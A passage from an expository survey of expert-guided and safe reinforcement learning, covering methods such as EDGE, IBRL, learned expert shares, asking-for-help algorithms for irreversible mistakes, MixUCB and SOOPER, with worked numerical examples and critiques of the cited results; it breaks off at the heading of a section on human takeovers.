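### Choosing at random from cautious estimates

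Berthelot and colleagues propose a method called EDGE, which trains several critics and treats their disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. The cautious value of an action is

lowest estimate − κ × (highest estimate − lowest estimate)

where κ sets the degree of caution. The expert then acts with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−(expert's cautious value − learner's cautious value) / τ))

where a larger τ brings the choice closer to a coin toss. Suppose two critics value the expert's action at 9 and 10, and the learner's at 8 and 14. The learner's action has the higher average, 11 against 9.5. With κ = 1, however, its cautious value is 8 − 6 = 2, while the expert's is 9 − 1 = 8. With τ = 3, the expert acts with probability 0.88. The learner still acts 12% of the time, so the critics keep receiving evidence about its actions. The best settings differed widely between tasks, with κ ranging from 0.12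 to 4.05 and τ from 0.17 to 8.51.

### A comparison on four tasks

Each older method was first tested on its own tasks with its own experts, so the original results do not show which works best. Berthelot and colleagues built all of them on the same base learner, soft actor-critic, and gave each the same number of tuning trials. They then trained every method for a million steps on four simulated tasks, with 50 random seeds for CheetahRun and 100 for each of the other three tasks.

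In Plane3DCircle, an aircraft has to fly a circle at a set altitude, and a crash ends the episode. In FourTank, two pumps have to be controlled to hold water levels in connected tanks. GlassFurnace is a slow heating process with several zones. All three use PID controllers as experts. In CheetahRun, a rhythm generator drives a simulated two-legged animal to run, without feedback from its body.

The table gives average returns. For the learning methods, the average covers the middle half of the runs. The experts' figures are plain averages over 16 to 20 runs.

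| Method | Plane3DCircle | CheetahRun | GlassFurnace | FourTank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert alone | 4,766 | 291 | 4,315 | 246 |
| Learner without expert | −6,099 | 666.9 | 5,406 | 243.1 |
| IBRL | 9,536 | 813.5 | 5,413 | 239.4 |
| JSRL, first part of each episode | 9,291 | 817.5 | 5,405 | 239.0 |
| JSRL, first part of training | 9,651 | 773.5 | 5,409 | 237.2 |
| Residual learning | 3,211 | 738.8 | 5,424 | 250.4 |
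| EDGE | 9,409 | 751.2 | 5,416 | 242.7 |

An expert made the largest difference on the aircraft task, where the unaided learner mostly crashed. On CheetahRun, every form of guidance helped, although the expert's own return was less than half the unaided learner's. On GlassFurnace, guidance changed the final return by less than half a percent.

The paper's text and table are inconsistent on FourTank. According to the text, no method with an expert beats the unaided learner by more than about 1% on FourTank or GlassFurnace. In the table, residual learning scores 250.4 on FourTank, 3% above the unaided learner's 243.1. The other four methods score slightly below the unaided learner.

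The researchers also detuned the controllers during training, and they added a constant error to the expert's actions and noise to the observations during deployment. These tests changed how the methods ranked. On the aircraft task, residual learning had the lowest return of the guided methods under normal conditions, but it was the only one to keep a positive return under the deployment disturbances.

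### Three failure modes and their causes

Berthelot and colleagues call the first failure a critic blind spot. In states where IBRL's critic rates the expert's action above the learner's, the system executes the expert's action and stores the result. It collects no new evidence about the learner's action in those states, but the learner's policy still trains on the critic's estimate of that action. Such states persist if the expert is nearly as good as anything the learner can find. In a test on FourTank with 50 seeds per method, IBRL scored 239.7 and the unaided learner scored 244.0 (one-sided p = 0.031). The same test on GlassFurnace found no harm.

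The effect on final returns is therefore small, and appeared on one of the two tasks. On the aircraft task, the blind spot seems to have slowed learning more than it limited the final result. After 300,000 steps, a version of EDGE that always took the higher-value action and ignored disagreement scored 2,293. Choosing at random raised this to 6,109, penalising disagreement raised it to 5,468, and doing both raised it to 6,230. But IBRL, with its own tuning and a million steps, finished slightly ahead of EDGE.

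Residual saturation occurs when a weak expert's actions need larger corrections than the cap allows. Berthelot and colleagues use it to explain why residual learning scored 3,211 on the aircraft task while the other guided methods exceeded 9,000. The same cap helps when the expert is strong. On FourTank, residual learning matched the controller from the first evaluation, while other methods needed hundreds of thousands of steps. The corrected aircraft also scored below its controller's 4,766, which the cap alone does not explain, since a correction of zero would have preserved that score. The learner may have learned harmful corrections, or the controller's average may be imprecise because it comes from few runs that varied widely.

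Buffer poisoning affects the form of JSRL in which the expert acts only at the start of training. If the controller is badly tuned, the learner's buffer fills with poor experience, and the learner gets no further help. With a strongly detuned controller, this form of JSRL scored −6,590 on the aircraft task. EDGE scored −4,745, but it was hardly robust either, since it reached about 6,230 in equally long runs with the intact controller. On CheetahRun, this form of JSRL lost most of its return under detuning, and no other guided method had a comparable drop.

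### A rule for choosing before training

From these results, Berthelot and colleagues derive a rule based on the expert's quality, whether failure ends an episode, and the disturbances the designer expects.

| Situation | Recommended | Known to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Expert at 90% or more, failure does not end the episode | Residual learning | IBRL |
| Expert at 60% or less, failure does not end the episode | IBRL, or JSRL by episode | Residual learning |
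| Failure ends the episode | JSRL by episode, or EDGE | Residual learning |
| Badly tuned expert during training | JSRL by episode, or EDGE | JSRL by training phase |
| Errors or noise during deployment | Residual learning | None named |

The first three rows apply only when none of the disturbances in the last two rows is present. Each percentage is the expert's return divided by the return that reinforcement learning achieves without the expert, so the designer needs a short trial run or a published result from a similar task. If neither exists, the rule treats the expert as weak. The paper's figures of 98% for the FourTank controller and 36% for the CheetahRun expert instead match division by the return of the best learning method. Dividing by the unaided learner's return gives 101% and 44%. The rule gives the same advice either way on these two tasks.

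The rule is best treated as a set of hypotheses, since most of its rows are based on a single task and the researchers wrote it after seeing the results. It does not cover experts between 60% and 90%, such as the furnace controller at 80%. It also does not recommend the two methods with the highest returns on the aircraft task, the only task where failure ends the episode.

### Learning the expert's share of control

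A designer who must know the expert's quality before choosing a method has to decide largely in advance how much control to give the expert. *Adaptive Expert Guidance for Efficient On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Affinita, Xu and colleagues, 2026) instead has the system learn the expert's share of control during training. Its base learner is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which improves a policy using only fresh experience.

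Their method divides each episode into blocks, usually of 100 steps. At the start of a block, a random draw gives control of the whole block to the expert with probability λ, the expert share, and otherwise to the learner. After a block, the system calculates its advantage:

advantage = reward in the block + discounted value of the state at its end − value of the state at its start

A positive advantage means the block went better than the critic expected from that starting state. The learner's policy trains on the advantages of its own blocks. It also learns from the expert's blocks by training to imitate the expert's actions.

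The share trains by the same policy-gradient rule as the policy, which makes choices with good results more probable. For λ, the rule multiplies the advantage of each expert block by 1/λ and that of each learner block by −1/(1 − λ). Expert blocks occur with probability λ and learner blocks with probability 1 − λ, so these factors cancel on average:

λ × (average expert advantage / λ) − (1 − λ) × (average learner advantage / (1 − λ)) = average expert advantage − average learner advantage

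The expert's share therefore rises while its blocks do better than the learner's, and falls once the learner's do better. The comparison is fair because the draw doesn't depend on the state, so expert and learner start their blocks from the same mix of situations, as in a randomised trial that runs throughout training. The system doesn't need a model of the expert or its action probabilities.

Blocks matter because the result of a single action depends mostly on the actions that follow it. When Affinita and colleagues switched control at every step, the measured gap was close to zero or negative. Longer blocks show the gap more clearly, but the same amount of experience contains fewer of them. The best compromise on their tasks was about 75 to 300 steps per block.

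### Why the expert does not withdraw without a price

Once the learner merely matches the expert, the two averages are equal and λ stops moving. The expert then keeps whatever share it has, and the learner may never act alone. Imitation makes this more likely, because it draws the learner towards the expert's level. Affinita and colleagues therefore subtract a price from the gradient:

change in λ = step size × (average expert advantage − average learner advantage − c × σ)

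Here σ is the standard deviation of the block advantages, and c is the penalty, set to 0.3 on every task. Because the penalty is in units of σ, the same c can work for rewards on different scales. The share starts at 0.5 and is capped at 0.7, so the learner always gets some practice.

Consider one update with a step size of 0.03 and four episodes of one block each. The expert's two blocks have advantages of 1.5 and −0.5, and the learner's have 0.5 and −1.5. With λ = 0.5, the multipliers are 2 and −2, so the four contributions are 3, −1, −1 and 3. Their average is 1.0, which equals the gap between the expert's average of 0.5 and the learner's of −0.5. The standard deviation is 1.29, so the price comes to 0.3 × 1.29 = 0.39. The new share is

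0.5 + 0.03 × (1.0 − 0.39) = 0.518

If the gap were only 0.2 with the same spread, the expert's new share would be 0.5 + 0.03 × (0.2 − 0.39) = 0.494. The expert would lose a little control even though its blocks were still better.

With no penalty for using the expert (c = 0), the expert's share of control was still above zero at the end of training on 13 of 25 control tasks. On average, the expert was withdrawn after 17.4 million steps with c = 0 and after 0.6 million with c = 3. Returns were highest with c = 0.3, because a higher penalty removed the expert before the learner had gained enough from it.

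Under a learned share, imitation ends when the expert's blocks end, but a fixed penalty for departing from the expert applies throughout training. *Expert-Guided Online Reinforcement Learning for Stable and Sample-Efficient Control of Dynamical Systems* (Manna, Naha and Adib Yaghmaie, 2025) adds the squared difference between the learner's actions and a cloned expert's to the learner's objective, with a constant weight α. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the learner reached the expert's level in 200,000 training updates instead of 700,000. For linear systems, the paper proves that the final policy's extra cost is at most α/2 times the average squared difference between the best policy's actions and the clone's, a limit that does not shrink with further training.

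### Results on 34 tasks

Affinita and colleagues tested the method on 25 continuous control tasks and nine grid worlds, with five seeds and 20 million steps per task. The experts were partially trained policies and a deliberately noisy planner. In the table, speed is the median number of steps to reach 75% of the best return any method achieved on a task. Final return is a fraction of the best method's return, averaged over all 34 tasks.

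| Method | Steps needed (millions) | Final return |
|---|---|---|
| Learned expert share | 5.1 | 0.958 |
| JSRL | 5.8 | 0.889 |
| Cloning, then PPO | 6.0 | 0.834 |
| Share falling to zero over 1 million steps | 7.0 | 0.823 |
| Share falling to zero over 5 million steps | 8.7 | 0.860 |
| Kickstarting (imitation with an adapted weight) | 10.1 | 0.789 |
| PPO without an expert | 11.9 | 0.665 |

The learned share was the fastest method on 16 of the 25 control tasks, with a median speed-up of 2.55 times over PPO. In the grid worlds, cloning followed by PPO was faster, taking 4.3 million steps against the learned share's 7.8 million, but its average final return was 0.649 against 0.960. The learned share's lead over JSRL may partly reflect the choice of base learner, because JSRL was designed for learners that can reuse old experience and the researchers had to adapt it to PPO. The comparison did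 not include IBRL, residual learning or EDGE.

Another experiment varied only the quality of the expert, a planning controller that balanced a pole on a cart, by changing the masses in the controller's model. The expert's share of control reached zero after 9.8 million steps when the model was exact and after 2.2 million when its masses were 90% too low. Even with this worst controller, the learner outperformed PPO by the end of training.

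Even an expert that always fails can help. In a continuous version of Frozen Lake, a controller followed the shortest path across slippery ice, passed too close to the holes and never reached the goal. The learner that started from the controller's guidance reached the goal in 98.5% of episodes, compared with 28% for JSRL and 0% for PPO alone. This fits Uchendu and colleagues' theory, in which an expert needs to lead the learner to useful states but doesn't need to act well in them.

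On three of the 34 tasks, however, the learner acting alone finished with a lower score than its expert. In CartpoleSwingup, the learner scored 661, the expert 693 and PPO without guidance 754. In ReacherEasy, the scores were 899, 927 and 955 respectively. On both tasks, the learner therefore did worse with guidance than PPO did without it. In DoorKey-Random, a large grid world where the agent must find a key, the learner scored 0.69, the expert 0.86 and PPO without guidance 0.03. Guidance helped a great deal there, but discarding the expert after training would have lowered performance.

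### When to deploy the expert as it is

Berthelot and colleagues recommend deploying the controller alone on FourTank and GlassFurnace because, they say, no guided method beat it within a million steps. Their own results do not support this for GlassFurnace, where the controller averaged 4,315 and every learner about 5,400, a gain of 25%. On FourTank, residual learning scored 250.4 and the controller 246, a gain of only 1.8%.

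Whether a small gain is worth pursuing depends on how much reward is lost during training and how long the system will run. A million steps on FourTank is 2,000 episodes. If the learner trained on real tanks and averaged 20 points less per episode than the controller, it would lose 40,000 points. At a gain of 4.4 points per episode, the plant would need about 9,100 further episodes to recover that loss. Residual learning would probably lose much less, because it starts at the controller's level. Training in an accurate simulator would avoid the loss.

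It is better to deploy the expert unchanged when the possible gain is small, the system will not run long enough to justify training, or a single bad action could do more damage than later gains could offset. In the last case, designers can also keep the expert as a safe fallback. If they expect sensor noise or actuator errors, the aircraft results favour a bounded correction that leaves the expert in place.

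### What the price leaves to the designer

Learning the expert's share of control from data partly settles how to weigh the expert against the learner. The share is based on how much better the expert's blocks currently are than the learner's, and it is updated as the learner improves. But the designer still decides how large the expert's lead must be for it to keep control, and sets the penalty for using the expert accordingly.

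In the earlier example of a clinician who can see a hidden marker, suppose each patient is one block, the clinician cures 90% and the learner can never exceed 60%. With equal shares, the standard deviation of the outcomes is 0.43, so the default price is 0.13. The clinician's lead of 0.30 exceeds this price, and the clinician's share rises to its cap of 0.7. Suppose instead that the clinician reads the marker less accurately and cures 70%. The lead is then 0.10 and the price is 0.14, so the clinician's share falls to zero, and the clinic loses ten cures per 100 patients for as long as the learner treats them alone. At a price of 0.1, the clinician would have continued to treat patients.

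Neither price is correct in general. If the aim is a system that runs without the expert, some loss may be acceptable. If the expert's time is expensive, the price should reflect that cost. Affinita and colleagues suggest that the share could be used to ration calls to costly experts, but their price would need to change for this purpose, because it grows with the variability of the outcomes and the cost of a clinician's hour does not.

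A single share also averages over situations. Suppose the expert is better by 1 point in a tenth of blocks and worse by 0.2 in the rest. Its average lead is 0.1 − 0.18 = −0.08, so the system withdraws the expert everywhere, including where it is clearly better. IBRL and EDGE can keep the expert for those cases because they choose separately in each state, but they depend on the critic's estimates being right there. A designer who knows which situations are rare or dangerous could extend the method by giving them separate shares.

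Withdrawal is also final in this design, because once the expert's share reaches zero, the system collects no more expert blocks and cannot detect whether the expert has become better again. If a furnace ages or the patients change, the designer would have to reserve a small share for the expert or restart the comparison when performance drops.

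## Asking for help when a mistake cannot be undone

The methods described so far treat a mistake as lost reward. A learner that runs a set of water tanks badly for a thousand steps can make up the loss later, but it cannot undo an aircraft crash or a patient's death. Irreversible mistakes change what a learner should aim for and when it should ask the expert for help.

### Why trying everything fails

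An ordinary regret guarantee means that the average loss per round falls towards zero. To achieve this, a learner has to try every action that might be best. This is acceptable only if the learner can recover from every error, which most theory assumes in some form. Bandit theory usually assumes a limit on the loss that one action can cause. Reinforcement learning theory often assumes that the learner is reset after each episode, or that it can get from any state to any other. Some work compares the learner only with the best it could still do from its current state. By that standard, a learner that has wrecked its robot counts as optimal, because nothing it does afterwards makes any difference.

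*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty of learning when mistakes cannot be undone with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". One of two untried actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. A learner on its own can only guess which is which, but a single reply from an expert who knows the answer solves the problem.

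### Multiplying the chances of survival

An earlier paper by Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, builds this into the learner's objective. A catastrophe is any irreparable harm. The payoff μₜ of step t is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that step, given that none has happened yet. The learner tries to maximise the product of the payoffs, which is its chance of getting through the whole run:

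P(no catastrophe in T steps) = μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

A learner that is 99.9% safe at every step has about a 37% chance (0.999^1,000) of getting through 1,000 steps safely. Its average payoff is within 0.001 of perfect, so it looks excellent by the usual measure. To have a 99% chance of getting through, it would need to be about 99.999% safe at each step.

Regret in this setting is the expert's product minus the learner's. If the expert never causes a catastrophe, the learner in the example has a regret of 0.63. The goal is for regret to approach zero as the planned length of the run, T, increases. A falling average risk per step is not enough to achieve this. If a learner's risk per step is 1/√T, it falls from 10% in a run of 100 steps to 1% in a run of 10,000, but the learner's chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout the run falls from about one in 38,000 to practically zero.

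The total can shrink as the run gets longer because the designer sets the learner's parameters for the planned length. A learner set up for a longer run asks more questions overall and acts alone only when a case more closely matches past ones.

The learner never observes the payoffs, so after a step without a catastrophe it cannot tell whether the risk was zero or 5%. It learns only from queries, in which the expert shows what to do in the current situation and the learner does it. The number of queries should grow more slowly than T, so that the learner gradually becomes self-sufficient.

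### Why occasional questions are not enough in general

Plaut and colleagues prove that a learner cannot, in general, be both safe and self-sufficient. If the share of steps on which it asks for help shrinks toward zero, then in the worst case its regret approaches 1, meaning that it almost certainly causes a catastrophe the expert would certainly have avoided.

In the proof, each situation is a random number between 0 and 1, and this range is split into many equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe. The other carries a small risk that peaks in the middle of the section and falls to zero at its edges. The safe action varies from section to section without any pattern, so the agent cannot use an answer from one section to work out which action is safe in the next.

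Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million steps and 1,000 queries. At least 90% of the sections never receive a query, and the learner guesses wrong in about half of those. With the steepest slopes the proof allows, each wrong guess carries an average risk of only one in 40,000 of a mistake that cannot be undone. But the learner makes about 450,000 wrong guesses, so its chance of avoiding such a mistake throughout is roughly one in 77,000.

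### Asking when a situation is unfamiliar

A learner can do better only if answers carry over from one situation to another. Plaut, Zhu and Russell call their version of this assumption local generalisation. If x is the current situation and x′ an earlier one, then

| μ(x, expert's action for x) − μ(x, expert's action for x′) | ≤ L × distance between x and x′

where L is a constant. Suppose a doctor has shown the learner how to treat a patient with a 3.0 mm spot on an X-ray, and the next patient has a 3.1 mm spot. If L is 0.02 per millimetre, repeating the treatment adds at most 0.2 percentage points of risk. If the danger jumps at 3 mm, size in millimetres is the wrong measure of distance, and a better one would place the two patients far apart.

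The sections in the proof above also satisfy this assumption, so it is not sufficient by itself. The expert's policy must also belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn from examples. A common measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the largest number of situations to which a class can assign two actions in every possible combination. The rule "treat any spot above a certain size" has dimension 1, since no threshold treats a small spot and leaves a large one alone. A rule that can switch 10,000 times has a dimension in the thousands. If the VC dimension is finite and the situations do not cluster too tightly, the following algorithm works:

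1. In a small random share of steps, the learner queries the expert and lowers the weight of every candidate policy that would have acted differently. This is a version of Hedge, the weighting method for advisers.
2. In all other steps, it draws a policy according to the weights, and this policy proposes an action.
3. The learner then finds the nearest stored situation in which the expert chose that same action. If it is too far away, the learner asks the expert, follows the answer and stores it. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.

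Hedge limits how often the learner departs from the expert. The distance check limits the damage from each departure, because even a wrong action is one that the expert chose in a similar situation. The total added risk is at most the number of departures times L times the permitted distance. The designer shrinks the permitted distance for longer runs, fast enough that this total approaches zero. The learner does not need to know L.

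If n numbers describe each situation, the bounds are of the following order, apart from logarithmic factors:

regret: T^(−1/(2n + 1))

queries as a share of all steps: T^(−1/(4n + 2))

Both approach zero, but very slowly when n is large. Ignoring constants, an agent in a million-step run needs to ask for help on 10% of its steps if n is 1 and on 72% if n is 10. Halving that share would take a run 64 times longer in the first case and about 4.4 trillion times longer in the second. For a clinical record with dozens of entries, the theorem proves that self-sufficiency is possible in principle but gives no usable estimate of when a doctor could stop answering questions.

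### When one action decides what follows

The 2024 model compares the learner and the expert in the situations the learner meets. A learner could therefore steer into a hopeless position and incur no further regret, because the expert would fail there too. The 2025 paper removes this loophole by comparing separate runs of the expert and the learner from the same start, in a Markov decision process with infinitely many states, irreversible actions and no resets. If the expert reaches Heaven and the learner reaches Hell, the learner loses reward at every later step.

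The algorithm barely changes. Each time the learner departs from the expert's choice, the probabilities of the states that follow shift slightly. The sum of these shifts limits the chance that the learner ends up in a worse state than the expert would, and the learner loses at most T points if it does. The sum shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/(2n + 2)), so total regret grows in proportion to T^((2n + 1)/(2n + 2)). The number of queries grows at the same rate. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that these rates are only slightly slower than linear when n is large, and suggest that an initial set of recordings could greatly reduce the need for queries.

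This learner ignores rewards and learns only from the expert's answers, so the theorem guarantees only that it will approach the expert's performance. Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gave the first regret bound for learners that ask for help to avoid traps. Its learner can approach the best possible reward even if the expert is mediocre, provided that the expert never takes a fatal action and sometimes takes the best one. But it needs a finite list of possible environments, each with finitely many states.

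*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) replaces the distance check with pessimism. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the paper's Bayesian agent also assigns some probability to a large negative reward, such as −100. Suppose its familiar routine earns 0.9 per step, and a new plan would earn 1 per step unless it leads to −100 per step forever. A 0.1% chance of the bad outcome makes the new plan worse than the routine. If the predicted value of even the best plan drops to −1, which takes about a 2% chance of the bad outcome, an expert takes over until the prediction recovers. The agent also hands over control at random times, less and less often, to learn from the experts' strategies.

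Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent comes to perform about as well as its best expert. They also prove that the agent's own choices never cause a kind of event that no expert has caused before, provided that a sufficiently short program can recognise that kind of event. Nobody can build this agent exactly as specified, because its prior covers every computable environment and cannot itself be computed.

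### Asking when an estimate is too uncertain

If a designer can tolerate losses up to a known size, the learner can ask far less often. In *MixUCB*, Su, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) study a bandit problem in which the learner sees a description of each case before it acts. The learner keeps every reward model that fits both the rewards it has seen and the expert's past choices, and uses these models to calculate a range of plausible rewards for each action. It selects the action with the highest upper limit, but if that action's range is at least Δ wide, the expert acts instead.

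Suppose drug A's success rate is between 0.5 and 0.9 and drug B's is between 0.6 and 0.7. The learner selects A, whose range is 0.4 wide. With Δ = 0.3 it asks the expert, and with Δ = 0.5 it gives A. A's success rate can be at most 0.4 below that of the best drug, because no drug is better than 0.9 and A is no worse than 0.5. In general, as long as the ranges contain the true values, any action the learner takes without asking falls short of the best one by at most Δ. The learner sometimes asks unnecessarily. If B's range were 0.1 to 0.2, A would certainly be better, but a learner with Δ = 0.3 would still ask.

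For linear reward models with d parameters, the number of queries is at most of order

d² × log T / Δ²

Doubling the length of the run therefore hardly changes the limit, while halving Δ quadruples it. The result depends on the learner using the expert's choices as evidence. If it learned only from its own trials, the range might never narrow and the queries might never stop.

Queries have a price even when the expert charges nothing, because an imperfect expert sometimes picks a worse action. If c is the average loss per query, including any fee, the total regret from Q queries is at most about

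c × Q + Δ × (T − Q)

A lower Δ makes the learner's own actions safer but leads to more queries. The best compromise is a Δ of order (d²c/T)^(1/3), which gives regret of order (c × d² × T²)^(1/3), up to logarithmic factors. To guarantee that this is no worse than learning alone, c must be at most of order d/√T, so a run four times as long needs an expert who loses half as much per answer.

In a synthetic test with three actions and a noisy expert, the learner stopped asking for help after about 100 steps when it saw only the expert's action, and within 30 when it also saw the resulting reward. Both versions earned less in total than a learner without an expert, because the expert's choices were poor, but they avoided the very low rewards that the unaided learner received early on. A third version, in which the expert revealed the expected reward of every action, earned more than the unaided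 learner.

Su and colleagues also used data on a robot that picks up food with a fork, heart disease records and medical images. The versions that learned from the expert's choices, with or without the rewards for those choices, did better than the version given a reward for every action. Linear reward models fitted the data badly, but a linear rule for choosing the right action worked well. On the medical images, the best linear reward model earned a tenth as much reward as the best linear classifier. In the two medical tests, the simulated expert always gave the correct label, so part of the success came from the expert never making a mistake.

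The safety guarantee means little in these tests. Rewards ran from 0 to 1 and Δ was 0.5 or 0.625, so the rule permitted actions worse than the best by more than half the scale. The guarantee also assumes a linear reward model, which does not hold for these data. Performance fluctuated for a while after the queries stopped, when a real expert would no longer have been involved.

A learner that asks an expert for an answer doesn't have to follow it. In *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026), one model learns how to correct each expert's answers, and another estimates, before the learner asks, how much error would remain after correction. The paper's regret bound covers both wrong queries and the errors the learner makes while learning to correct the answers.

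### Returning to a safe policy in time

In a task with many steps, the learner has to hand over control while the expert can still prevent harm. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, address this with an algorithm called SOOPER. Its expert is a cautious fallback policy, trained in a simulator or on old recordings. The system measures harm as a cost, separately from the reward, and the designer sets a budget for the expected total cost of an episode. Before each step, the system adds up two quantities:

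cost so far + pessimistic cost of taking the proposed action and then following the fallback

The learner acts if the cost so far plus a pessimistic estimate of further cost is below the budget. Otherwise the fallback acts. The pessimistic estimate is the prediction of a learned model of the environment, plus a penalty that grows with the model's uncertainty. Suppose the budget is 10, the cost so far is 4 and the model predicts a further cost of 3. With a penalty of 2, the sum is 9 and the learner may continue. With a penalty of 4, the sum is 11 and the fallback takes over. As the model improves, the penalty shrinks and the learner can go further, including into states that the fallback would avoid.

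The learner does its bolder exploration inside the model. A simulated episode ends wherever the fallback would take over in reality, and the learner then receives a cautious estimate of the reward the fallback would earn from there. This encourages it to find safe routes that earn more than the fallback. It also receives a bonus for visiting states where the model's predictions are uncertain, which produces the data needed to widen the safe region.

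Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode of training. Total regret over N episodes grows in proportion to √N times a factor for how hard the environment is to model. The proof assumes that the fallback keeps to the budget under every model the system considers possible at the start, and that the uncertainty estimates are correct. In practice, the system estimates uncertainty from the disagreement between several neural networks, and these estimates are not guaranteed to be correct.

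The hardware test used a small remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The fallback came from a physics simulator, and the system made 60 decisions a second. In five training runs, the final policy earned roughly twice the fallback's reward, and the measured cost stayed within the limit throughout. SOOPER also stayed within the limit in five simulated tasks whose dynamics differed from those the fallback had trained on, and it performed at least as well as every other method that met the limit.

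A budget for expected cost still permits disasters. If a crash has a cost of 1 and the budget is 0.1, a policy that crashes in one episode out of ten is within budget. The race car can start again after a crash, but for a system that cannot, the designer would have to set the budget from the chance of surviving every episode, which is the product of the chances of surviving each one. A 99% chance of getting through 100 episodes requires a crash risk of about 0.01% in each.

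*Conformal Policy Control* offers another way to use a safe policy when nobody trusts the model of the environment. It uses data from the safe policy to calculate how far an untested policy may depart from the safe one at a risk level the user sets. The guarantee holds for a finite amount of data, even if the user has not identified the correct class of models.

### Why protecting the average is not enough

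MixUCB limits the loss from each action the learner takes alone, and SOOPER limits the expected cost of each episode. Conservative bandits, an older approach, constrain only the learner's running total reward. *Conservative Bandits* (2016) introduced them for businesses that want to explore without losing revenue. In *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020), the constraint is that the learner's total reward must always be at least 1 − α times what the default action would have earned.

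*Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that each use of the default builds up a margin that the learner can later use to explore. Suppose the default earns 0.7 per round and α is 0.1. Nine rounds of the default earn 6.3, while the constraint requires 5.67. The learner can then try something that earns nothing in the tenth round, because the requirement for ten rounds is exactly 6.3. In practice, learners often stay with the default for much longer than the constraint requires. *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020) attributes this to overly cautious estimates of the margin, since an idealised version of the learner that knew the true values had almost the same regret as an unconstrained one.

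This rule is sensible for an online shop, but in a hospital it would allow a fatal experiment on the tenth patient because the first nine treatments had succeeded. According to *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025), methods that keep strictly to such constraints generally assume that no single step can do unlimited damage and that the default exceeds the requirement by a known amount. The first assumption fails when harm is irreversible.

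### Learning when to ask without having met the expert

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner that can use an expert only after training, whereas all the learners above can consult the expert while they learn. A novice policy masters a set of training tasks, then faces harder or different ones beside an expert who can do them. At each step, a separate coordination policy decides which of the two acts, so it can return control to the novice after the expert has acted. The paper's benchmark, YRC-Bench, has 19 environments: three grid worlds, 11 video games and five simulated robot tasks in which an arm follows written instructions.

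Each step under the expert's control incurs a fee. The score averages performance over fees from zero up to roughly what the expert earns per step, so handing over the whole task at the highest fee earns about nothing. The methods included:

- fixed rules, such as always using the novice, always using the expert or tossing a coin at each step
- random handovers with a tuned probability
- confidence rules, which call the expert when the novice's preferred action barely stands out from the others
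- Deep SVDD, a neural network that flags observations unlike those in training

Most of these methods need a threshold or a probability, which a designer cannot tune without the expert. Danesh and colleagues therefore tuned them on the training tasks, with a deliberately undertrained policy standing in for the novice and the real novice standing in for the expert. Methods tuned this way came first in 14 of the 19 environments. The approach requires a rough idea of how badly the novice will do on the new tasks, and the researchers left out environments where they could not make the setup realistic enough.

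No method came first in more than three environments. Random handovers with a tuned probability beat more sophisticated methods in several environments, and confidence rules clearly outperformed Deep SVDD in ten. For comparison, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train coordination policies with the real expert on the real test tasks, which the other methods could not do. These policies did substantially better than the best of the other methods in ten environments. Better tuning of the other methods made little difference, so their main weakness seems to be that a single threshold is too simple a rule for deciding when to ask.

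The success of random handovers on YRC-Bench does not apply to fatal risks, because the benchmark measures average reward in games and tasks that restart after a failure. Suppose a run contains ten dangerous moments, each with a 10% chance of catastrophe if the novice acts alone and none if the expert does. If a coin toss decides who acts at each step, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 0.95^10, or about 60%. A detector that catches nine out of ten dangerous moments raises it to about 90%, even if it also calls the expert at many harmless moments.

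### What has to be true when the learner asks

The expert must answer before the learner has to act, as it does in Plaut, Zhu and Russell's model. A learner that makes 60 decisions a second has about 17 milliseconds for each one. A stored policy can respond in that time, but a person cannot. Sharing an expert also causes delays. If one operator serves 20 robots, and each independently needs help 2% of the time, a robot that asks for help will find another robot already needing it about a third of the time.

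Liaw and Plaut consider a learner with no expert, which can either act or abstain. They prove that if losses are unlimited, a learner that acts in the first round no matter how unfamiliar the case is can have infinite expected regret. If every case is far from anything familiar, no learner can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than linearly, and the sensible policy is to abstain every time. Their algorithm acts only in cases close enough to familiar ones, and stops acting where the evidence shows harm. This requires abstaining to be safe, which is often true for a clinic that can postpone a treatment but not for an aircraft in the middle of a turn.

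The expert must also be able to keep the system safe when it takes over. A car moving at 3 metres per second that can brake at 4.5 metres per second squared needs one metre to stop. If the learner hands over half a metre from an obstacle, even a perfect driver will hit it. SOOPER guards against this by estimating how safe the fallback would be from the point of handover. A learner that asks only when its own confidence drops has no such check. The expert's general reliability also matters, because a learner with zero regret against an expert who is 99.9% safe per step has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps safely. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if no expert is almost always safe, it may be better not to use AI for the task.

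Finally, the learner must recognise that a situation is unfamiliar. The theorems assume that it measures distances perfectly, and the 2025 paper compares this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has built. Even small failure rates matter because the risks accumulate. Suppose a learner meets 1,000 unfamiliar situations, each with a 5% chance of catastrophe if it acts alone, and fails to notice 1% of them. Its chance of causing a catastrophe is 39%, even if the expert handles all the others without error.

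Even a perfect detector can fail when relevant information is hidden from the learner. In the earlier example, patients with and without the marker look identical to the learner but need different drugs. The distance between them is zero, so local generalisation fails, and the learner gives the second patient the same drug as the first without asking for help. Someone who knows that the marker exists has to tell the learner to refer such patients to the clinician.

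## Human supervisors who take over from a robot

A robot that asks for help has to detect that it needs help. If a person instead watches the robot and can take over at any time, the person decides when to help, and the learning algorithm has to interpret the takeover afterwards. The timing of the takeover is evidence about what the robot had been doing, while the person's motions are evidence about what it should have done instead. These two kinds of evidence can differ in quality, since a supervisor may correctly judge that the robot is stuck but free it clumsily.

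### Four readings of the same takeover

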